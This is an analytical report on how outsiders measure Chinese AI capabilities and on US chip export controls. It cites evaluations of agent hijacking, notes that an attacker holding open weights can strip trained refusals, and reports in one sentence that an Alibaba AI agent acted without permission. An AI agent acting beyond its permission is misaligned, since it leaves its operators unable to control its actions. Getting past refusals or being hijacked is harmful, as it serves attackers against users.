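The three models score almost the same on mathematics because all of them are near the top of the scale, but the gap is large on PortBench and the hacking challenges. CAISI's overall result therefore depends on which tests it includes and on its decision to weight every field equally. PortBench protects well against memorised answers, but outsiders can't inspect it for faults.

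Results also depend on how a tester runs the model. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, so a tester who doesn't know how to get the best from a foreign model can underrate it. CAISI's own results for GLM-5.2 varied slightly, from about 21 percent on a test of writing software exploits in the July assessment to 24 percent in another it published about two weeks later. CAISI also left in place the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model, which an attacker with the weights can remove. The safeguard tests therefore show only the minimum that a determined attacker could get from it.

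Testing can also correct first impressions. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on 16 July that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 might rival the best American systems. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed them on cyber tasks. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI had asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times. On a separate test of 41 exploit tasks, it never became able to run any code it chose on the target, which the leading models managed in 20 tasks on average.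 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain the weakness. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a complete attack on it is weak evidence of how the model would do against a well-protected target.

### Counting chips and electricity

Analysts can also estimate how much computing a programme can do by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the running time. They estimate the number of chips from sales figures, customs records, factory output and reports of smuggling. Satellite images of data centres help, because cooling equipment and power lines show roughly how many chips a site can run. For example, if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run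 at most about 71,000 chips.

Remler reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has more than ten times China's computing power if it does not export advanced chips to China. Comments from Chinese companies also suggest a US lead. Zhipu has said it was pushing every chip to its limit just to run its models for users, and early in 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie said the gap with the United States might really be widening.

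Smuggling, shell companies and chip rentals abroad could still make the estimate badly wrong for a particular programme. China can also give a military project all the chips it needs despite a tenfold national disadvantage. And chip counts don't measure how well engineers use the chips, as DeepSeek demonstrated in January 2025.

### How DeepSeek's R1 surprised outsiders

In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, the model it used to make R1. It had trained V3 for about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to meet American export rules. A cluster of 2,048 chips could do that work in about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $5.6 million.

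DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and it matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on many tests. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the little-known company wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares. Many outsiders had underestimated how much DeepSeek could do with a limited supply of advanced chips.

Some then made the opposite mistake and took $5.6 million as the whole cost of catching up. DeepSeek had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded the cost of buying the chips. If the Department of War is right that DeepSeek and its parent held roughly 50,000 advanced processors, they had about 24 times as many as that training run needed. In that case, an estimate of the company's resources based on V3 would have been far too low. Analysts who judged R1 by China's supply of chips would probably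 have underrated the model.

### Intelligence assessments

Intelligence agencies can combine open evidence with satellite images, intercepted messages and human sources, so they may know things that no public study could find out. But their published assessments usually give conclusions without the evidence. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the US agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought the PLA probably planned to use language models to spread fake news, imitate people and support cyberattacks. These judgements are about intentions, so the public can't learn from them how well the systems work.

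The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, published that December, noted the country's progress on language models. Its judgement that the PLA was still experimenting with AI described the situation in 2024, and a year's delay matters more when assessing software than when assessing ships.

### What *Red Lines* found

Remler brought together most of the public evidence in June 2026. He sorts the risks to the United States into three domains: physical force, beliefs and information, and the economy. In each, the Chinese state can use AI directly, or Chinese models can spread abroad and give Beijing influence or help hostile groups. This produces six categories. Remler gives no numerical grades, but his main judgements are as follows:

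| Category | Remler's judgement |
|---|---|
| Military modernisation | Useful for intelligence analysis and planning, but not ready for wide use in weapons |
| Help for hostile states and groups | Models can already assist with parts of a cyberattack; the biological risk is uncertain |
| Information control | AI already strengthens censorship, surveillance and influence campaigns |
| Presence in foreign systems | Models carry party views and security weaknesses abroad |
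| Industrial dominance | AI speeds up separate tasks, but does not yet run whole operations |
| Economic leverage | Low prices and open weights are making foreign users dependent |

Remler bases his military judgement largely on tests of civilian models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software tasks, the best Chinese models solved about 50 percent, against more than 55 percent for leading American ones. Remler thinks the Chinese models are good enough for selective use in headquarters. He doubts that large models are ready for weapons, because they use too much energy, respond too slowly over a network and perform poorly when an enemy jams signals. He regards these as engineering problems that China could solve, partly by shrinking models to run on smaller hardware.

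DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 percent on questions about virology laboratory work, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. Remler could not establish how much such knowledge would help someone make a biological weapon, and notes that the most rigorous studies leave out Chinese models. He also could not determine whether the political bias in Chinese models remains after foreign users retrain them, or how the PLA uses AI in operations, which he thinks only classified work can fully assess.

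Some of Remler's evidence soon became outdated. He emphasises CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. A month after his study came out, CAISI reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2. The study is also inconsistent. Remler lists Baidu among the seven leading Chinese developers in his summary but ByteDance in the main text, and he later claims that the SWE-Bench Pro results show Chinese models handling about three-quarters of software tasks, not half.

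His forecast on cyberattacks was more accurate. He warned that Chinese models might learn to carry out complex attacks without human help during 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Remler argues that Washington should worry less about how far behind China is and more about what Chinese models can do. The argument is convincing for surveillance, which a better American model does nothing to prevent. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where the size of the gap still matters because defenders with a better model may find and repair flaws before attackers can use them.

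### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates from 2026 put the gap between four months and a year. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder (Clark, 2026), describes AISI's finding that the gap in cyber abilities had shrunk since 2025. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) is at the high end of the more recent estimates, saying that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

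| Source | Gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields |
| Remler, June 2026 | 3 to 12 months | Chinese models over the previous two years |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | GLM-5.2 |
| AISI, in Clark, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 | Open-weight models in cyber |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Outlook for Chinese models |

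Rankings make the gap look smaller. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, the South Korean reporter 박 (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as fourth on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model. Such figures are consistent with a gap of several months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also only three points behind GPT-5.5 on the school mathematics test, although CAISI put it eight months behind overall.

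The measured gap also depends on the type of task and the timing. AISI found a longer gap when models had to carry out a whole attack than when they did short, separate tasks. If a Chinese model is four months behind when it comes out, and its successor takes five months to arrive, the gap can reach nine months before it closes again. A comparison with models on public sale also leaves out stronger ones that American companies keep to themselves.

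In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China said that Washington could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cyber. Their main example, Zhipu's newest model, came about five months after Mythos Preview, which suggests a lead slightly shorter than six months but doesn't show that the lead has gone. Together, the government tests suggest that the best Chinese models released in spring and summer 2026 were roughly four to eight months behind.

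### From public models to military power

If one country's chatbots are six months behind another's, the gap between their armies' AI may be larger or smaller. The PLA might use an old model because its officers are slow to trust new ones, or it might use a secret system trained on military data. Software that recognises submarines from sound may have nothing to do with language models, and none of CAISI's tests measures it.

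Public models still matter, because armies use them. Remler cites reports that Anthropic's Claude models helped American forces choose targets in Iran in 2026, where those forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Any benefit would also have depended on American intelligence, weapons and trained staff, so the same model could be much more useful to one army than to another. Outsiders find these other factors the hardest to see in China.

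Analysts' employers may also influence their estimates. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal during the missile gap. A defence agency or think tank today may attract more money and attention by portraying China as strong. The Chinese magazine that translated *Red Lines* made this accusation in an introduction, where the editors wrote that the study did not represent objective facts and that its list of threats served to lobby for the suppression of China. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) republished the introduction.

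Outsiders can also underestimate a closed programme. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test took place the following month. Today, officials responsible for export controls look more successful if China is far behind, and CAISI belongs to the department that enforces those controls. Companies that want to sell chips to China benefit if the gap looks small, because they can then argue that the controls have failed. CAISI reduces the risk of bias by choosing its tests in advance and publishing most of its scores. Readers of a public intelligence assessment have no comparable way to check whether it overstates or understates what a programme can do.

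## What China publishes, what it withholds, and its reply to the charge

Chinese companies and officials publish a lot about civilian AI and very little about military AI. Anyone with enough chips, including foreigners, can download a Chinese model and test it, but only Chinese regulators can read the safety assessment its developer filed.

### Models, papers and registers

Developers that release open weights usually also publish a technical paper. DeepSeek went further in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 after eight outside experts had reviewed it. R1 was probably the first leading language model to go through peer review at a journal.

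In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety tests. It put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000. It denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train V3 may have included text written by other AI systems. The reviewers could judge whether the method made sense, and other laboratories could try it, but nobody outside the company could check the cost or the denial because DeepSeek released neither its accounts nor its training data.

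Since 2022 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required companies to register algorithms that can influence public opinion. Under rules from 2023, chatbots and other generative services for the public must also pass a security assessment. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has approved, which totalled 302 by the end of 2024. Each entry names the product and its provider, but the regulator does not publish the assessment.

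The assessment method is public. A technical document from 2024, which later became a national standard, calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Staff check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. A foreigner could ask the same chatbot similar questions, but couldn't find out what score the company reported.

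### Safety frameworks and promises

These assessments mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes twice a year, found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A national standards committee did address those risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, which mentions knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons and recommends that developers test regularly for loss of control. The framework shows outsiders what worries officials, but it is only guidance and doesn't oblige anyone to publish test results.

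Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models in tests before release, and be more open about what the models can and can't do. No outside body checks whether they keep these promises. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute dismissed such companies' commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

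The most detailed Chinese work on frontier risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Their July 2025 framework sets two limits for each type of risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the red line should not be deployed until its developer has reduced the danger. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against these limits and found none over a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Other researchers can repeat many of the tests on open-weight models. But the framework doesn't bind companies, and the laboratory can't test models that developers keep private.

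### Papers on military AI

China's official papers on military AI set out principles but give almost no facts about particular systems. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) describes a position paper on regulating military AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative and a white paper on arms control. These documents call on major powers to act prudently, keep military AI under human control and avoid an arms race. Outsiders can cite these principles against Beijing in a debate, but cannot tell from them whether a particular drone complies.

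China has been a little more specific about autonomous weapons. In a paper for UN talks in 2022, it described the unacceptable kind as lethal, free of human control throughout its operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that chose its own targets but could be switched off would apparently fall outside this narrow category.

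### What is missing

The largest gap on the civilian side is in tests for dangerous capabilities before release. The Future of Life Institute looked for such tests in the documents released with nine companies' main models. For DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, it found nothing on biological, chemical or cyber risks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 had scored 43.2 percent on finding flaws in real software, but presented the score as an achievement rather than part of a risk assessment. By contrast, Anthropic described tests of Claude Opus 4.7 in which nine biologists and two chemists probed how far the model could help someone make a known weapon.

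The companies may have run tests they didn't publish. Z.ai gave the institute some information about its internal safeguards in a survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond to it.

The PLA hasn't published rules on who must approve an autonomous weapon, how engineers test it, or when an operator may let software choose the target. It doesn't report accidents with military AI. Since November 2025, civilian network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but to the authorities, not the public. Some incidents do become public, such as one in which an Alibaba AI agent acted without permission. The institute's reviewers discussed it and credited the company with handling it properly.

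### How Chinese and American developers compare

The institute asked seven experts, one of whom works in Beijing, to grade the nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
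| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | D- |

The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Nationality explains only part of the difference, since xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies and an EU company, Mistral, came last.

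The index also measures openness in a way that suits American companies. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary steps, such as signing the EU's code of practice, reporting to the G7 or answering the institute's own survey. Chinese companies have less reason to take most of these steps. Developers get no credit for publishing weights under any of the 37 indicators, and under one they get credit for preventing users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard once the weights are public. The institute gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, but the reviewers couldn't see what companies had filed with regulators.

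The F grades for risk assessment are harder to excuse, because a company can publish a summary of its biological and cyber tests under any legal system. Meta's overall grade improved after it began publishing more.

### Beijing's case for secrecy

Chinese scholars argue that openness is more dangerous for the weaker side. The United States has about 3,700 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, roughly six times as many as China, so China depends more on hiding its launchers. Yuan says Beijing fears that AI-equipped American surveillance systems could find its nuclear forces on land and at sea, and that precise conventional or nuclear weapons could then destroy them. Better missile defences might stop the few missiles that survived. Qi points out that a state unsure whether its weapons would survive an attack may feel it must use them early or lose them.

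This is a good reason to hide the location of launchers and the software that protects them, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rules for approving autonomous weapons or a general description of past accidents. Some Chinese scholars accept that their country could disclose more. Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, thinks transparency about nuclear and other strategic forces will be hard to achieve soon, and he would begin with civilian risks. Qi suggests that the two armed forces might eventually share some of their testing practices.

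Beijing also complains that Washington punishes Chinese companies for succeeding in public. In January 2025 the commerce ministry objected that new American controls would hurt companies worldwide, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*, 2025). It was still protesting in October 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). In July 2026 Asia Times, a Hong Kong news site, quoted a Global Times commentary arguing that China's open models had become good enough to frighten American laboratories, and that Washington was trying to preserve its lead for as long as possible.

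American controls may well discourage Chinese openness, but there is little evidence that they were meant to punish it. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before Chinese open models were a serious concern. When it put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, it cited the company's contribution to China's military modernisation. Openness does give Washington evidence to use against Chinese companies, however. American researchers identified PLA suppliers from public contract notices, which have since gone offline.

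### How closed Western programmes are

The charge of hypocrisy is stronger. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is public, and requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before development and again before use, but the Pentagon doesn't publish a list of those it has reviewed. A December 2024 law requires annual reports to Congress on approvals and deployments, so members of Congress can see more than the public can.

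Even a supplier may not know what the American military does with its model. The Future of Life Institute reports that journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use didn't cross the company's limits because a person had made the final decision, a claim outsiders can't check.

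American companies also keep their strongest models from the public. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, but the Commerce Department used export-control powers to suspend it within days, later lifting the restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. These restrictions may have been sensible, but they left foreign governments with less to examine than they get from a typical DeepSeek release.

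METR, an independent American organisation that evaluates AI systems, had more access. It used Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers speed up. Chinese officials could make the same argument for keeping their data secret.

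Beijing is therefore right that Western programmes are closed too. The difference is that people inside and outside Western programmes have objected publicly. METR could publish its estimate, and it wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost a contract. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. No Chinese company has had a comparable public dispute with the PLA, and no independent group has published a critical assessment based on a Chinese developer's internal data.

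American checks have large gaps too. Anthropic chose to give METR access and decided what readers could see. California requires developers to report serious safety incidents but keeps the individual reports confidential.

### China's draft export controls

Chinese openness may now depend more on government permission. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register planned transfers and state who will receive the technology and for what purpose.

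The draft export controls would ban some exports outright, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The banned exports include the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. They also include software that uses AI to write and alter malicious code.

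Other models would need a licence. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the state-owned magazine South Wind Window, a model would qualify if it met any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

The computing threshold is high. Engineers estimate the operations used in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters active at one time and by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The limits on size and rank are likely to cover more models. According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion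 parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it ranks in the top ten.

Most of these models would fall outside the controls because the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. ERNIE 5.0 would not, because Baidu has kept its weights private. The ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, with almost immediate approval. This suggests that the exemption covers weights that are already public, while a new release of a restricted model would first need a licence from the ministry.

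No company would need a licence to sell foreign customers access to a model over the internet, but one with a top-ten model would need at least an automatic licence to publish the weights. Even if the extra paperwork is trivial, the requirement would give officials a point at which they could stop a release. They could later make approval less automatic without writing a new system of controls.

Beijing has considered tougher measures than those in the October draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written before the draft came out, described options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models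 inside China. The consultancy Trivium China thought the talks could change how Chinese companies release weights.

The ministry gives safety as its main reason. It also says, in a text published by the state broadcaster CCTV, that other major economies control such exports. Preventing the spread of software for cyberattacks is a reasonable aim, and it resembles Washington's reason for suspending Fable 5. But Beijing also wants to keep valuable companies. 荣 links the draft to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026.

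If Beijing applies the rules as it has described them, foreign laboratories will keep testing most leading Chinese models. If it starts refusing licences for the best models, outsiders will lose their most reliable evidence about Chinese AI, while Chinese officials will know more than before about what their companies have built.

### China's offer to other countries

The draft also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 and wants to base in Shanghai. This applies to technology for training people, sharing AI and writing rules together. Asia Times reports that China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. It also quotes Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, who argues that Washington wants global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent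 disadvantage, while China wants a fairer say in them.

A government with few chips and little money may benefit more from a cheap model that its own engineers can run and inspect than from an American company's safety report. Membership could also give poorer countries a say in rules that the United States and the European Union would otherwise write. But the activities the ministry has promised to support are civilian, and none would let a member see how the PLA tests or uses AI.

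## How the United States restricts chips, computing power and Chinese models

Because the United States cannot inspect the PLA's AI systems or make Beijing describe them, it has tried since 2022 to limit the inputs to China's whole AI programme, starting with chips. Nvidia designs most of the best AI processors and TSMC makes nearly all of them, so an American licensing officer can block a shipment without knowing which PLA unit, if any, would benefit.

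This approach uses the location of a company's headquarters as a substitute for knowing what the company does. American officials justify this by pointing to military-civil fusion, arguing that if they can't tell which Chinese firms supply the army, they have to treat all of them as possible suppliers. Most of the burden falls on ordinary businesses. The controls also limit large projects much more effectively than small ones. The leading American companies train their models on tens of thousands of advanced chips or more, whereas software that recognises ships in satellite images may need only a few dozen, which Beijing could obtain under almost any rules. Export controls are therefore more likely to hold back China's best general-purpose models than any particular weapon.

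### From the first chip rules to the H200

The Biden administration announced the first controls on 7 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, uses the same measure, and its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* gives the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Nvidia's H200 can do about 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800.

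The 2022 rule applied to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but had slower links to other chips. DeepSeek later trained V3 on it. In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has fast memory. Training depends mainly on calculation speed, but the speed of a finished model often depends on how quickly the chip can read its memory, so the H20 was still useful for serving customers.

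| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8 | Above the limit for case-by-case licences |

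In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In August the administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the three months to late October.

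The Trump administration had meanwhile dropped a much broader plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before Biden left office, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of some advanced closed models. It would have given close allies easy access and set limits for most other countries. Smaller buyers could have bought chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP without a full licence, which the White House equated to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

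That announcement also created doubt about an older rule. Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says this requirement stayed in force throughout, but BIS only made that clear in guidance on 31 May 2026. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department itself had created a loophole during the intervening year, and nobody knew how many chips had been exported through it. The guidance did not recover those chips, and data centres that otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing theirs until further notice, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains.

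In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect the following month by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6.5 terabytes a second.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions require an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample from each batch, and the buyer to screen its own customers to stop unauthorised remote use. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped for use in the United States. The text in the Federal Register also requires the exporter to show that Chinese orders won't take factory capacity away from American ones. The new policy did not extend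 to Chinese companies' sites abroad, which still faced a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company could have had a better chance of getting H200s for a site in China than for one abroad.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

A Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent them from a data centre in a third country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American export controls therefore did not prevent such rentals.

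The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that freedom. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and deliberately ignoring the signs is no defence.

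Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. Operators must combine the totals for data centres that share work and data as a single system, so they cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings. The rule also applies if an operator changes how it uses its chips after they arrive. For example, a data centre that bought chips for European customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies access above the threshold.

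Two news reports misstated where or when the rule applies. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", but Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described it as covering those in the embargoed countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story from 16 November, said that the rule had taken effect immediately, but it took effect three days later, when the government published it in the Federal Register. The 90-day period is for data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the affected companies, although Johnson applied it to pending chip sales.

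| What the rule covers | When it applies |
|---|---|
| New chips for data centres that will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | From 19 November 2026 |
| Data centres that already served them above the threshold | They must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Exports of advanced chips to the five added countries | From 19 November 2026 |
| Shipments already on their way, if they meet certain conditions | 30 days' grace |

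The five added countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there even if no Chinese company is involved. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter reports the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says exporters must do this monthly. An exempt American-owned data centre in Malaysia is still subject to the separate limit on serving Chinese companies.

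BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. According to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Singapore replied that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws, and was discussing the details with American officials. The rule also gives chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements fewer ways to convince a foreign factory that their products aren't advanced AI chips. Huawei's use of shell companies to order from TSMC shows why Washington wanted that change.

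Online shops and social media companies still do not need a licence to rent chips for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show a user. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. But the same chips can train a language model overnight, so the exception works only if the data centre can tell what its customer is running.

### What Washington learns from the rule

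Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether anyone from the embargoed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The Associated Press summarised this as a duty for overseas data centres to identify their end users. For example, a data centre operator must find out who owns or controls a Singapore subsidiary before it can decide whether it needs a licence.

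The rule therefore lets BIS gather intelligence as well as restrict access. BIS learns from licence applications who wants a large amount of computing power and where, and the reports on American-owned sites give it a partial record of chips in five countries where it fears diversion. Until November 2026, officials trying to estimate how much computing power a Chinese developer rented had to rely mainly on leaks, corporate records and voluntary disclosures from data centres.

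American officials will still have incomplete information. An operator knows how many chips a customer rents, but it may not know whether the customer is training a chatbot or a system for the PLA. Dishonest customers can hide their owners, and customers who rent less than the threshold may never appear in an application. If BIS refuses almost every application, Washington will learn even less about what Chinese companies are doing, because they will have more reason to use domestic or smuggled chips. A rented chip stays in a building that American officials may be able to visit, and its owner can cut the customer off.

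### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor with 3,000 H200s, and an AI developer from Hangzhou rents 1,000 of them through a subsidiary in Singapore. Each chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the developer has access to a total TPP of 15.8 million, well above the threshold. The subsidiary's location makes no difference, because its ultimate parent is in China. If the arrangement began before 19 November, the operator needs a licence by 17 February to continue it.

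If the developer had rented only 500 chips, it would have had access to 7.9 million TPP, and the operator would not have needed a licence for that rental. Another 300 H200s at a linked site in Thailand would raise the total to 12.6 million, which is over the threshold. The operator would also have to watch its other Chinese customers, because BIS's explanation of the rule refers both to "an entity" and to "companies" headquartered in the affected countries. Morrison Foerster advises businesses to comment on how officials should add up computing power.

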